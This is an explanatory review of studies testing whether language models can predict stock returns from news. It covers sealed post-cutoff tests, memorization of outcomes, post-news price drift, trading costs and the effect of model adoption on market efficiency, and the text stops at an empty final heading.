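Testing a model on data from after its training cutoff ensures that it can't have memorized the outcomes, but researchers can still report results selectively. Suppose a researcher tries 20 worthless strategies with independent results. Each has about a 2.3 percent chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2 by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37 percent. With 100 strategies, it is about 90 percent. If the researcher reports only a strategy that passes, readers can't tell it from a real discovery.

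Pre-registration means writing down hypotheses and tests before seeing the results. It is standard in some other sciences but rare in finance. Dehkordi and colleagues made it part of a protocol with six safeguards.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| One-time unsealing | Repeated looks at the test period | Locked the 2026 prices until the plan was final, and logged every access |
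| Inputs without look-ahead | News or data from after the forecast | Gave every input the time at which it became public |
| Masked identities | Recall of what happened to a company | Removed names, dates and price moves, then measured how often models still recognised the company |
| Selection on validation data | Choosing the model that happens to do best in the test | Chose models and settings on two quarters of 2025 |
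| Fixed plan | Hypotheses that change after the results | Recorded a hash of the plan and the code |
| Record of trials | Unreported failures | Logged every variant, 545 by the time they tested the trading strategies |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. This lets anyone check that the published plan is the one the researchers fixed on 28 October 2026. But the test period had ended three months earlier, so the researchers had already lived through it. Five of the six had also seen average price reactions for a period that included early 2026, in their earlier study with Kargarzadeh as first author. Locking the plan kept them from tuning the models on the 2026 outcomes, but a plan written before January 2026 would have offered more protection.

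### The sealed S&P 500 test

The test covered whichever companies were in the S&P 500 on each day from July 2024 to July 2026. The first year was for training, the second half of 2025 was for validation, and January to July 2026 stayed sealed. A filter picked the company-days whose news looked most important, which left 13,748 cases over 140 trading days in the sealed period, or about 98 a day. At 9:15 a.m., each model received the masked news published since the previous close.

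The main models are decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. Dehkordi and colleagues fine-tuned one, the open-weight encoder Laya-Fin, on the first year's news and returns. They used three commercial models, d1-ultra, span-02 and drex-v2.0, as released. A text-generating model, the kind most other studies test, was only a baseline on about 2,000 cases. The table shows the average daily IC between each model's forecasts and company-specific price moves.

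| Model | Close to close, Oct–Dec 2025 | Close to close, Jan–Jul 2026 | Initial reaction, 2026 | Drift to the close, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-Fin | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Laya, before fine-tuning | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.037 | −0.017 |
| d1-ultra | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| span-02 | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| drex-v2.0 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.002 |
| Text-generating baseline | 0.052 | 0.001 | – | – |

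Laya-Fin's IC rose from 0.055 to 0.065 (t = 3.64) in the last quarter of 2025, then fell to 0.020 (t = 1.67) in the sealed period. At the end of 2025 it had also seemed to predict drift (0.054, t = 2.89). None of the five main hypotheses held up for it. The closest was that its judgement of the day's reaction would help predict the following week, with a p-value of 0.054, or 0.27 after correcting for five tests.

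Some of the fall was to be expected, because the researchers had picked Laya-Fin for its high score in the last validation quarter, and a winner's score usually includes some luck. That can't be the whole explanation, since they had chosen the commercial models on the earlier quarter and those models' scores also fell by about half. Perhaps news was harder to trade on in 2026. The commercial models may also have memorized data from 2025. They came out in October 2026, and their undisclosed training data may cover 2025 more fully than 2026. Dehkordi and colleagues argue that memorization of the test period would have raised the 2026 scores. This is right, but it doesn't rule out memorization of the validation quarters.

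The text-generating baseline is weak evidence about models such as GPT. It has so few cases that the standard error of its IC is roughly 0.03 in each period, so the fall from 0.052 to 0.001 could easily be due to chance.

#### Before and after the open

The commercial models' forecasts matched the initial reaction but not the drift. When the researchers sorted each day's companies by d1-ultra's forecast, the top fifth's overnight move exceeded the bottom fifth's by 0.81 times a typical daily move. After the open, no model's IC differed significantly from zero.

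Part of that overnight success is not forecasting, because pre-market trading had been going on since 4 a.m. d1-ultra's IC with the initial reaction was 0.115 when the latest article came out between 8:00 and 9:15, 0.061 when it came out between 4:00 and 8:00, and 0.024 when it was older. The later articles may have carried more important news. Their writers may also have seen the price move, and removing mentions of price moves from the text doesn't remove their effect on its tone.

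Memory can't explain the missing drift. A model that remembered how a share did on a given day would have an advantage after the open as well as before it, so contamination should have made drift appear even if there was none.

The best estimate is zero, but seven months are too short to exclude a small signal. For Laya-Fin, the 95 percent interval for the IC with the drift runs from −0.014 to 0.037, which includes the 0.027 that He obtained with Llama-2 embeddings. That IC was enough for a high Sharpe ratio before costs when trades were spread over many shares.

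The models' predictive power came mostly from earnings days, according to an analysis that the researchers added after unsealing the data. Only 1,128 of the 13,748 cases fell on a day with a scheduled earnings report. On those days, Laya-Fin's close-to-close IC was 0.125 and 0.106 in the two validation quarters and 0.134 in the sealed period, so it did not decline. In the other cases, its IC in the sealed period was 0.013. For d1-ultra, the earnings-day IC was 0.238 with the initial reaction and 0.034 with the drift. Earnings news is easier to classify than most news, but investors can interpret it just as easily.

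#### Judging whether the market went too far

A late trader could still profit by recognising when the first move was too small. Dehkordi and colleagues compared each day's price move with the move that d1-ultra's forecast implied. In 5,021 cases the actual move fell well short of the forecast, which would be underreaction if d1-ultra was right. But on average, the price in these cases moved in the opposite direction to the forecast on the day itself, and 20 trading days later it was still 1.04 typical daily moves from its starting point in that opposite direction. The forecasts were therefore probably wrong, rather than the market having underreacted.

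d1-ultra's reading of the day's news accounted for 0.82 percent of the company-specific variation in daily returns. When the model could see the price move and was asked to explain it, the figure rose to 15.8 percent. Explaining a move afterwards is far easier than predicting it. The explained moves were no more likely to last than the unexplained ones.

The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether their predictions were right. Laya-Fin's probabilities were off by only 6 percentage points on average, far less than those of the overconfident commercial models, but this was because it gave nearly the same probabilities to every company.

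#### Recognising masked companies

To test the masking, the researchers showed each model 400 masked cases from 2025 and asked it to pick the company from four in the same sector and of similar size. Guessing based only on how much news each company usually gets would be right 28 percent of the time. The commercial models were right in 62 to 74 percent of cases and the original Laya model in 32 percent.

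A model can recognise a company without remembering its returns. When the researchers restored the names in 5,923 cases from the sealed period, d1-ultra's close-to-close IC rose only from 0.026 to 0.029. This small gain can't rule out memory, because a model that recognises most companies through the mask gains little from seeing their names. The original Laya model is better evidence against memory, because it barely recognised the companies and its forecasts still matched the initial reaction and not the drift.

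#### Trading on the forecasts

The simplest strategy bought some stocks and shorted others at the open, then closed its positions the same afternoon. With Laya-Fin's forecasts, its Sharpe ratio was 0.35 before costs and −6.03 after a charge of 10 bp per trade, compared with 0.10 and −6.41 with d1-ultra's. Restricting the portfolio to Laya-Fin's most confident forecasts and holding until the next day's close raised the ratio to 1.88 before costs, but it was still negative after costs, at −0.38. The only main strategy that made money after costs held one stock long and one short on a handful of days.

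The researchers also compared each strategy with 100 portfolios built on random signals for the same news. None beat 95 of the 100, even before costs. This comparison is more convincing than their other hurdle, the deflated Sharpe ratio, which asks whether a result beats the best that luck would produce in a given number of trials. Over 139 days, a daily Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.085, and the best of 545 random draws lies on average 3.1 standard errors above zero:

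hurdle = 3.1 × 0.085 = 0.26 per day, or a little over 4 per year

GPT-4's Sharpe ratio of 2.97 in Lopez-Lira and Tang's test would not have cleared the hurdle over so short a period. The hurdle is also too high for sealed data because it adjusts for 545 trials, most of which were choices of filters, models and settings made on the 2025 data. Luck in those choices doesn't improve a strategy's results in 2026.

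After unsealing the data, the researchers showed that it can be misleading to search for conditions under which the forecasts predict drift, such as a type of news or agreement between models. Of 75 combinations of model and condition, 8 passed a strict test on both validation quarters. In 2026, the effect had the wrong sign for five of the eight and was close to zero for the other three. Some of the strategies built on these combinations had reached Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 at the end of 2025, but all of them lost money after costs in 2026.

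#### How far the result reaches

The sealed test covers only large companies, so it can't rule out the drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found mostly in small ones. It does make similar drift in large companies in 2026 much less likely. Laya-Fin's own failure is weaker evidence, because the researchers trained it only once, with a single pass through the data, instead of the planned three runs. They also kept the three commercial models after all three had exceeded the planned limit on recognising masked companies. They disclose both changes.

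Two authors work for Zanista AI, which sells the news feed used in the study, and a third works for TailState Intelligence, which prepared the data. These ties are no obvious reason to distrust the finding that prices already reflect the news, because a company that sells news gains little from it. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are private, which is a bigger problem than the authors' ties.

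The researchers have pre-registered a further test on news published after 21 October 2026, by which time all the models were on sale. Its first hypothesis is that the commercial models will lose more accuracy than baselines that can't remember anything. The test period will last at least three months and include the earnings season of early 2027.

### Older models after their cutoffs

Drift looks different in a broader and longer sample. A repeat of the embedding tests used only news from after each model's pre-training, so neither model could have memorized the returns, which were measured from one market open to the next. For RoBERTa-large, tested from 2020 to 2025, a forecast one standard deviation higher was followed by a return 8.65 basis points higher (t = 11.28). For the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, tested from 2023 to 2025, the difference was 7.77 basis points (t = 6.92).

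Much of this success didn't require a language model. He also forecast returns from the average past return after each category of news, such as upgrades or profit warnings. When he put both forecasts in one regression, the embeddings' contribution fell to 4.31 bp for RoBERTa and 4.34 bp for Llama-2. The category averages contributed more, at 8.49 and 6.47 bp respectively.

These results are compatible with the sealed test. They come from years of data rather than seven months and include small companies, and the regressions could also exploit overreaction.

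Kirtac's positive results for LLaMA-3 also come from data after the model's cutoff, excluding January to May 2024 as a buffer. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain them, though they may still reflect the initial price reaction to the news.

### Before earnings and after bad news

Matching news to returns by calendar date can create an apparent profit by itself. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, shows this with a trading rule that uses no language model. The rule buys a share for a day after a headline about better-than-expected earnings or an improved forecast, and shorts it after disappointing earnings or a lowered forecast. On headlines from 2026, the rule earned 32.0 bp per trade when Wang matched them to close-to-close returns by calendar date. It lost 6.7 bp when Wang used the minute of publication and traded from the next open. The whole profit came from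 178 headlines published after the close, which the first method treated as if a trader could have acted on them before the close.

The paper is mainly about trading agents, programs in which a language model decides what to buy and sell. Wang ran six models on 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, the return left after removing the effects of the market, company size, growth and momentum. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a single good run is weak evidence that a model trades well.

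Two of the models earned just as much without the headlines. This is weak evidence about how well they read news, because the agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, used headlines up to three days old, and had prompts whose news scores came from a word list.

#### Forecasting an announcement before it happens

Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, used the same companies for two tests around specific events. The first covers 598 earnings announcements. For example, if a company reports at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the agent decides at Friday's close, buys or sells short at Monday's open and closes the position at Tuesday's close. The agent sees recent headlines and prices and, in the fuller versions, competitors' results, short-selling data and insiders' trades.

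This is a different task from reading an announcement. Someone who reads Norvale's release knows that the company raised its forecast, but the agent has to guess on Friday what the company will report and how that will compare with investors' expectations. An agent that fails at this may still be excellent at interpreting news.

The agents did fail. The four models that covered every announcement got the direction right 47.3 to 54.5 percent of the time, and the threshold for significance was 54.2 percent. The agents mostly bought. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements. A rule that always buys earned 18.1 bp per announcement after costs, but it gained 71.2 bp in 2020 and lost 32.6 bp in 2026, so the result of an agent that mostly bought depended largely on the year. A logistic regression using only the numbers, not the text, earned 22.1 bp. No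 agent did significantly better than these simple controls, whose own average returns were not significantly above zero.

#### What the models remembered

Each agent made every decision twice, once with the company's name and the dates and once without them. An agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose training ended in January 2025, gained the most.

| Gemini-based agent, average per announcement | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
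|---|---|---|
| Return after costs, with the name | +32.6 bp | −25.5 bp |
| Advantage of the name over the blind version (alpha) | +30.3 bp | −22.0 bp |

The blind agent earned 1.4 bp before the cutoff, so nearly all of the 32.6 bp depended on the name. After the cutoff, the name seems to have hurt performance, although the interval for the −22.0 bp just includes zero. This resembles the distraction effect that Glasserman and Lin proposed. For the other three models that covered every announcement, the name changed the result by at most 7 bp.

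Wang also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only the ticker and the dates. It predicted the direction correctly for 59.2 percent of announcements before its cutoff of February 2026 and 53.3 percent after it. The first figure is clear evidence of memory, since chance would rarely produce it in about 460 cases. The decline is less certain, because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff and the gap of 5.9 points is little more than one standard error. A stronger sign is that the model took a position on 173 announcements before the cutoff and on none after it, although a model that had only learned its own cutoff date might do the same.

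In the other paper, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. Its recall was much better than for earnings days, perhaps because a month in which oil shares rose and technology shares fell is easier to remember than one company's two-day return relative to the market.

With the full inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna's agent did about equally well with and without the name. In the formula for remembered forecasts, L was above zero but γ was small. The Gemini-based agent's results show that researchers can't count on γ being small. The problem will probably persist in newer models. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's scores on general forecasting questions, relative to forecasts that older models made in real time, also drop at its December 2025 cutoff.

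#### Buying after a fall

The second test, which is closer to reading news, covered 409 occasions when a company's shares fell at least 3 percent on bad news. The agent read the headlines at the close and decided whether to buy the shares at the next open and hold them for 20 trading days.

Buying after every fall beat the average of the 56 companies by 0.94 percent (t = 2.02), mostly in 2020. When the Gemini-based agent saw the company names, it judged 368 of the 385 falls it assessed to be larger than the news justified, and it bought 96 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna bought 72 percent of the time. In 75 comparisons, no agent's choices were significantly better than buying after every fall. Shares did better than the rest when an agent had called their fall an overreaction, by 0.31 to 3.18 percentage points depending on the model, but these differences could be due to chance.

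The agents also estimated the risk of a further 10 percent fall. Without company names, their estimates were hardly better than a ranking by the size of the first fall. For the 2020 crash, the Gemini-based agent did much better with names, but it may have memorized which companies kept falling.

Every event from July 2026 on came after the cutoffs of all the models. No agent reliably made money on the 75 announcements or the 53 falls in that period, but these samples may be too small to detect an advantage of one percentage point over 20 days. The companies are also all large and still in existence, which makes buying after a fall look safer than it is. Wang ran each model only once, so the differences between models may be noise.

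### Live forecasts from the web

The strongest positive evidence comes from forecasts made before the outcomes were known, which rules out contamination. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) asked a commercial model about every company in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US companies, on each trading day from April 2025. They used the model's website after the close and before the next open. The model searched the web itself, chose what to read and rated each share from −5 to +5. By January 2026, they had nearly 156,000 ratings.

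Chen and Pu then bought the 20 shares rated highest for the next day at that day's open, gave larger companies more weight, and replaced the portfolio at the following open. The returns therefore exclude the initial reaction to the previous evening's news. The portfolio gained about 50 percent over the period, compared with 26 percent for the index. They report an alpha of 0.184 percent a day (t = 2.46) and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43. The daily alpha was 0.158 percent for the top 50 shares and 0.118 percent for the top 100, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 20.

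The model was less successful at picking losers. The 20 lowest-rated shares had an alpha of −0.129 percent a day, which is not significantly different from zero. Chen and Pu suggest that this is because good news is consistent across websites, while companies and social media users play down bad news. But the estimate for the losers is so imprecise that the model may be nearly as good at finding losers as winners. Lopez-Lira and Tang found instead that most of GPT-4's profit came from bad news, though they gave GPT-4 the headlines and included many small companies.

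Several problems make the size of the profit doubtful. Chen and Pu's tables show an alpha of 0.334 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23, both higher than the figures in their text. The text's figures fit the reported gain of 50 percent better, because the average return in the tables would have compounded to about 75 percent over the 158 days they cover. Even the lower Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.3 over such a short period.

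The adjustment for market risk also looks wrong. Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft had the highest average ratings, yet the portfolio's estimated beta was only about 0.3. This is probably because the standard market factors are measured from close to close and the portfolio's returns from open to open, so the two overlap for only part of each day. If the true beta was 1, the alpha would fall by about 0.1 percentage points a day, roughly half of the estimated 0.184. The rest could reflect skill, or nine good months for large technology companies, which the model favoured throughout.

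Across all shares and days, the correlation between the ratings and the next day's return was 0.00, so any skill was limited to the shares the model rated highest. The study can't show how much of that skill came from news, because the model could also read analysts' opinions, price histories and social media.

No one can repeat the experiment, because the web as it was in April 2025 no longer exists. Chen and Pu don't name the model and always used its latest version, so the results can't be attributed to a single model generation. Their approach still has an advantage over any backtest, but the evidence would have been much stronger if they had registered a plan before the first forecast.

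### Which generation was tested

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) gives another reason to prefer recent dates. Its 396 forecasting tasks run from May 2025 to June 2026 and let models look up the prices and news available at the time. Existing models' scores fell substantially over three successive periods, while a simple momentum rule's score stayed near 42. The models' scores could have fallen because they remembered less about later periods or because news became less useful for forecasting. A 30-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on outcomes up to December 2023 beat all the frontier models they tested, so training on the task may matter more than general ability.

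The table shows which models the evidence covers.

| Test | Model | Training ended | Clean test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | RoBERTa-large | Before 2020 | 2020–2025 |
| He | Llama-2 (13 billion parameters) | Before 2023 | 2023–2025 |
| Kirtac | LLaMA-3 | December 2023 | June 2024 – January 2026 |
| Dehkordi and colleagues | Text-generating baseline | April 2024 | January – July 2026 |
| Dehkordi and colleagues | Three commercial decision models | Undisclosed, released October 2026 | None yet |
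| Chen and Pu | Unnamed, updated during the test | – | April 2025 – January 2026, live |
| Wang, earnings and bad news | Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | January – November 2026 |
| Wang, earnings and bad news | Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | January – November 2026 |
| Wang, earnings and bad news | GPT-5.6 Luna | February 2026 | March – November 2026 |

GPT-5.6 Luna is the newest OpenAI model in any of these tests, and no one seems to have published a test of a GPT-6 model on news and later returns. None of these tests repeats Lopez-Lira and Tang's experiment with a GPT-5 model, which would mean giving it each overnight headline about thousands of companies, including small ones, and measuring the return from the open to the close. The evidence against drift in 2026 comes from large companies, and mostly from other kinds of models or other tasks.

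## Whether correct forecasts can be traded: speed, costs and adoption

Lopez-Lira and Tang's 34 bp a day is still the main estimate of what a trader could earn by using GPT-4's labels after the market opens. How much of that the trader could keep depends on how quickly prices absorb news and what the trades cost, and may also depend on how many other investors now use language models the same way.

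### How quickly prices absorb news

For overnight news, Lopez-Lira and Tang found an initial reaction of 306 basis points (bp), followed by 34 bp between the open and the close and 19 bp the next day, with no significant gain after that. About 85 percent of the total therefore came before a reader of the news could trade. For news released during trading hours, most of the move came in the first minute. Prices barely moved in GPT-4's direction between the first and fifteenth minutes, then drifted until the close. A trader who had already missed the first minute therefore lost little more by taking a quarter of an hour to react.

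Kargarzadeh and colleagues followed prices for longer. They first had a small GPT model label about 130,000 articles by type, such as earnings or product launches, and then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels to sort the rest of their 4.57 million articles. This cost 156 dollars in total. They counted all articles of one type about one company on one day as a single event, and assigned articles published after 4 p.m. to the next trading day. For each of 1.68 million events, they added up the company's abnormal returns from five days before publication to twenty days after. They reversed the sign for bad news, so a positive number always means a move in the direction of the news.

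For earnings news, shares moved 1.41 percent in that direction by the close of publication day and then hardly moved on average. Some of the early move was not a forecast, because 55 percent of all articles were follow-ups to a story already running. Counting only first reports reduced the move to 1.02 percent. The move also varied by source. Shares had moved 0.8 to 1.1 percent in the direction of articles from financial portals, aggregators, mainstream media and retail-analysis sites, but had not moved in the direction of press releases. Those outlets often write about price moves that are already under way.

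The study uses closing prices, so it can't separate the initial reaction on publication day from the drift later that day. It is more useful for measuring how prices move over the following weeks.

### Drift that the news did not cause

Between days 6 and 20, shares lost 0.62 percent relative to the benchmark after good news and 0.63 percent after bad news. Because the losses were almost identical, the direction of the news is very unlikely to have caused them, even though prices appeared to reverse after good news and to continue falling after bad news.

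Kargarzadeh and colleagues removed this effect with a placebo, the 364,405 events in which every article was neutral:

adjusted drift = s × (AR − b)

The adjusted drift is s(AR − b), where AR is the company's abnormal return, b is the average abnormal return of companies of similar size after neutral news, and s is 1 for good news and −1 for bad news. Suppose a company called Norvale trails its benchmark by 0.5 percent after good news, while similar companies with neutral news trail theirs by 0.9 percent. The raw figure of −0.5 percent suggests overreaction, but the adjusted drift is −0.5 + 0.9 = +0.4 percent, which suggests underreaction. After this adjustment, the average drift following both good and bad news was within 0.02 percent of zero.

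The zero average hides differences between types of news. The table gives returns in the direction of the news, in percent.

| Type of news | Five days before to publication day | Days 6–20, raw | Days 6–20, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends and other payouts | 0.22 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| Earnings | 1.41 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Analyst actions | 1.12 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Legal and regulatory | 0.83 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
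| Product launches | −0.03 | −0.73 | −0.18 |
| Economic news linked to the company | 0.04 | −0.76 | −0.34 |

The raw figures for legal news were misleading. Because 83 percent of it was bad, the general decline looked like a slow reaction to lawsuits. The apparent drift vanished once the researchers subtracted the placebo. After a correction for testing 17 types of news at once, only the results for payouts, earnings and economic news remained significant at the usual level.

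Even the earnings drift would be hard to trade. It was 22 bp over three weeks, and trading costs of 10 bp on the purchase and 10 bp on the sale would take 20 bp of that. With first reports only, the drift was 11 bp. The drift is also too slow for a one-day test to detect, which may be why Lopez-Lira and Tang found no significant same-day drift after earnings reports.

A strategy can profit from the background decline without using the content of the news. Betting against the direction of product and partnership news about small companies earned 15.8 percent a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.35. Selling short every small company that appeared in the news, whatever the news was, earned 15.9 percent with the same Sharpe ratio. A researcher who ran only the first test could easily attribute the profit to a language model.

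The placebo also weakens the study's evidence for the saying in its title, *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*. Shares moved 0.36 percent in the direction of a rumour on the day it appeared, but only 0.01 percent when the next ordinary report of the same type came out, which supports the first half of the saying. After takeover rumours, shares then gave back 0.37 percent between days 6 and 20, which fits the second half, but the study doesn't subtract the placebo from the rumour figures. For takeover news in general, subtracting it reduced the later fall from 0.46 to 0.05 percent.

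### The cost of a new portfolio every day

Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy buys and sells everything within a day. A trader with 100 dollars buys 100 dollars of shares at the open, sells short another 100 dollars' worth, and closes both positions at the end of the day. If a round trip (opening and closing a position) costs c bp of its value, the two legs cost 2c:

net return = 34 − 2c

Nothing is left when c reaches 17 bp, or 8.5 bp for each purchase or sale.

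Lopez-Lira and Tang's own figures are consistent with this. Their portfolio turned over 190.3 percent of its capital a day, so a charge of 10 bp per round trip reduced the average daily return by 19.0 bp, from 33.6 to 14.6 bp, and the Sharpe ratio from 2.97 to 1.29. At 20 bp per round trip, the portfolio lost 4.5 bp a day. The break-even cost is 33.6 / 1.903 = 17.7 bp. This is slightly above 17 bp, apparently because they count only changes in holdings from one day to the next. They therefore charge nothing for keeping a share with news on two consecutive days, although the strategy sells it at the close and buys it again at the open. Charging for the full positions, which averaged 196 percent of capital, gives a break-even cost of 17.1 bp.

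Lopez-Lira and Tang also tried moving only a quarter of the way to each day's new portfolio. Turnover fell to 46 percent, but the average return fell to 8.5 bp, so the break-even cost was still only 18.5 bp. At a cost of 10 bp, the Sharpe ratio was 1.34 instead of 1.29. They describe this version as more robust to costs, but it mostly takes smaller positions.

The next table shows how the break-even cost varies with the companies the portfolio holds. For the three size groups, the calculation assumes that the trader replaces both legs in full. The intraday-news portfolios hold their shares from the close of the news day to the next close.

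| Portfolio | Drift return per day (bp) | Break-even cost per round trip (bp) |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight news, equal holdings | 33.6 | 17.7 |
| – smallest third of companies | 73 | 37 |
| – middle third | 28 | 14 |
| – largest third | 0 | 0 |
| Overnight news, weighted by company size | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Intraday news, equal holdings | 49.9 | 28.6 |
| Intraday news, weighted by company size | 18.4 | 10.7 |

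A fund that invests more in larger companies, as most big funds must, would lose money trading on overnight news at a cost of only 3 bp. The intraday strategy remains profitable at higher costs, but it had only about a quarter as many company-days. The overnight portfolio still earned 25 bp a day before costs when it excluded companies below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange, so the profit doesn't come only from the very smallest companies.

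### Short selling and thin trading

Most of the drift is in the shares of small companies, which are the hardest to trade. After news that GPT-4 labelled bad, shares in the smallest third of companies fell another 0.70 percent between the open and the close, while those in the largest third rose 0.06 percent. After good news, shares in the smallest third gained only 0.06 percent. The strategy therefore depends on selling small companies short just after bad news.

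Many funds and private investors aren't allowed to sell short. Those who are must pay a fee for each night they borrow the shares. For shares in high demand, the fee can be 36 percent a year, or 10 bp a night. Someone who closes the position on the same day usually avoids the fee but still needs a broker who can find shares to lend. Lopez-Lira and Tang don't deduct borrowing fees. Neither do Kargarzadeh and colleagues, though they warn that fees would reduce the returns on their small-company strategies, which are mostly short positions.

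Price impact is the amount by which a trader's own order moves the price. The opening and closing auctions that Lopez-Lira and Tang use set a single price for everyone, so there is no gap between buying and selling prices to pay, but a large order still shifts the auction price. Traders often estimate the effect with a square-root rule:

impact ≈ σ × √(order size / daily volume)

Here σ is the share's daily volatility. Suppose a small company's shares have a daily volatility of 5 percent and trade 2 million dollars a day. A short sale that earns 70 bp before impact breaks even if the impact is 35 bp each way. Under the rule, an order of 0.49 percent of daily volume, or about 9,800 dollars, has that impact. The most profitable order is about 4,400 dollars and would earn about 10 dollars. The rule is rough, and volume usually rises on days with news, but even ten times that profit would not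 interest a large fund.

### Kirtac's returns after costs

Kirtac accounts for trading frictions more fully than most studies. The main test charges 5 basis points (bp) for each purchase or sale, limits each trade to 10 percent of the share's daily dollar volume, and gives larger companies more weight. In this test, LLaMA-3's portfolio earned an average of 34 bp a day net of trading costs between June 2024 and January 2026, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.85.

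Kirtac gives neither the return before costs nor the turnover, but the cost formula limits how large that return could have been. Replacing both legs completely every day takes four trades, each worth 100 percent of capital, and costs 4 × 5 = 20 bp a day. Kirtac's portfolio should cost less to trade because it trades only when a share enters or leaves the top or bottom fifth of the ranking. Its return before costs was therefore probably between 34 and 54 bp a day.

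Both figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Lopez-Lira and Tang's size-weighted portfolio earned 5.4 bp a day before costs on overnight news, in an earlier period when the drift was probably larger. Kirtac's portfolio also gives large companies more weight, yet it earned six times as much, even after costs. The most likely reason is that its close-to-close returns include part of the initial reaction. Delaying every trade by a full day would exclude that reaction. Kirtac describes this stricter test but reports no figures for it.

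The costs also look too low for some of the trades. The sample includes shares with as little as 50,000 dollars of trading a day and quoted spreads of almost 20 percent. For a trade at the limit of 10 percent of daily volume, in a share with a volatility of 2 percent, the square-root rule gives an impact of 63 bp, compared with the 5 bp that Kirtac charges. This matters less because large companies get extra weight and a small fund would rarely reach the limit. But Kirtac found that the models' scores predicted returns best for the least liquid shares, where a flat charge is least realistic.

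The reported gain of 180 percent over the whole period doesn't match the average of 34 bp a day, which would have compounded to about 280 percent at the stated volatility. A gain of 180 percent fits an average of about 26 bp a day. The difference of 8 bp is comparable to the costs that the study is meant to measure, so the results don't establish that anyone could have earned these returns.

### Attentive and inattentive investors

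If everyone can buy a good reader of headlines for a few dollars, competition should eliminate the drift. Lopez-Lira and Tang's model of underreaction, with its fast (attentive) and slow (inattentive) investors, shows how this would happen. The first price after the news is a weighted average of the two groups' valuations:

first price = w × attentive valuation + (1 − w) × inattentive valuation

The weight w is larger when attentive investors are more numerous or more confident. Suppose that after Norvale's announcement, attentive investors value a share at 52.26 dollars and inattentive investors at 51.74. If w is one half, the shares open at 52.00. Once the inattentive investors catch up, the price reaches 52.26, and this rise of 26 cents is the drift.

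A language model's valuation also reflects part of the news. If a model values Norvale at 52.10 when the shares trade at 52.00, an investor who follows it buys and profits. If a weaker model values them at 51.90, the investor sells short after good news and loses money. The capability threshold is the point at which the language model's valuation equals the market price. Below it, trading on the valuation loses money on average. The threshold is higher when more investors are attentive, because the first price is then closer to the full value.

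Lopez-Lira and Tang take the failure of small models such as GPT-2 as evidence for this threshold. However, they asked the models for a label rather than a valuation. In their theory, even a weak model gets the direction of the news right and misjudges only its size. Such a model would label Norvale's news "good", and the portfolio would buy the stock and earn the drift. GPT-2 failed because it often got the direction wrong, which the theory doesn't allow for.

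Their results for companies above the 20th percentile of size also don't clearly show a threshold. BART-Large had a Sharpe ratio of 3.32 for these companies, compared with 2.77 for GPT-4. The difference could be due to chance, but if a threshold exists for these companies, a model thousands of times smaller than GPT-4 seems to be above it.

The theory's prediction about adoption is more plausible. If half the inattentive investors start using the model that values Norvale at 52.10, and the weights stay the same, the shares open at 52.09 and the drift shrinks from 26 to 17 cents. If they all use a model that values the shares as accurately as the attentive investors do, the drift disappears.

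### The decline in returns

The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell while language models came into wider use. The standard errors in the last column are estimated from the number of trading days.

| Period | Trading days | Sharpe ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 64 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 251 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 250 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 105 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

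Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that adoption made prices more efficient. The decline is probably real, but this is uncertain. A straight line fitted to the four values, weighted by their precision, falls by 1.8 a year (p ≈ 0.03). Without the 64 days of 2021, it falls by 1.4 a year (p ≈ 0.16).

The timing of the decline doesn't fit the adoption of language models well. More than half of the total decline happened between late 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GPT-3.5 had been available since March 2022, but most people first used it through ChatGPT.

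Changes in market conditions could also have reduced the Sharpe ratio, though not just by making all price moves smaller, since the average return and the volatility would then have shrunk together. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory, calmer markets reduce the drift itself, because attentive investors face less risk when they trade to correct the price. The drift could therefore have been larger in the turbulent markets of 2022 than in 2023 even if no investor had used a language model. Adoption should also increase the initial reaction to a given piece of news, while calmer markets need not, so comparing initial reactions over time would help separate the two explanations.

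Memorization is another possible cause, because the small amount of later text in GPT-4's training data would most likely help with the first months of the test. Lopez-Lira and Tang reply that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 in predicting drift grew from about zero in 2021 to 8.9 bp in 2023. This makes it unlikely that later text helped GPT-4 alone, but if it helped both models, the effect would cancel out in the comparison.

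### Evidence from chatbot outages

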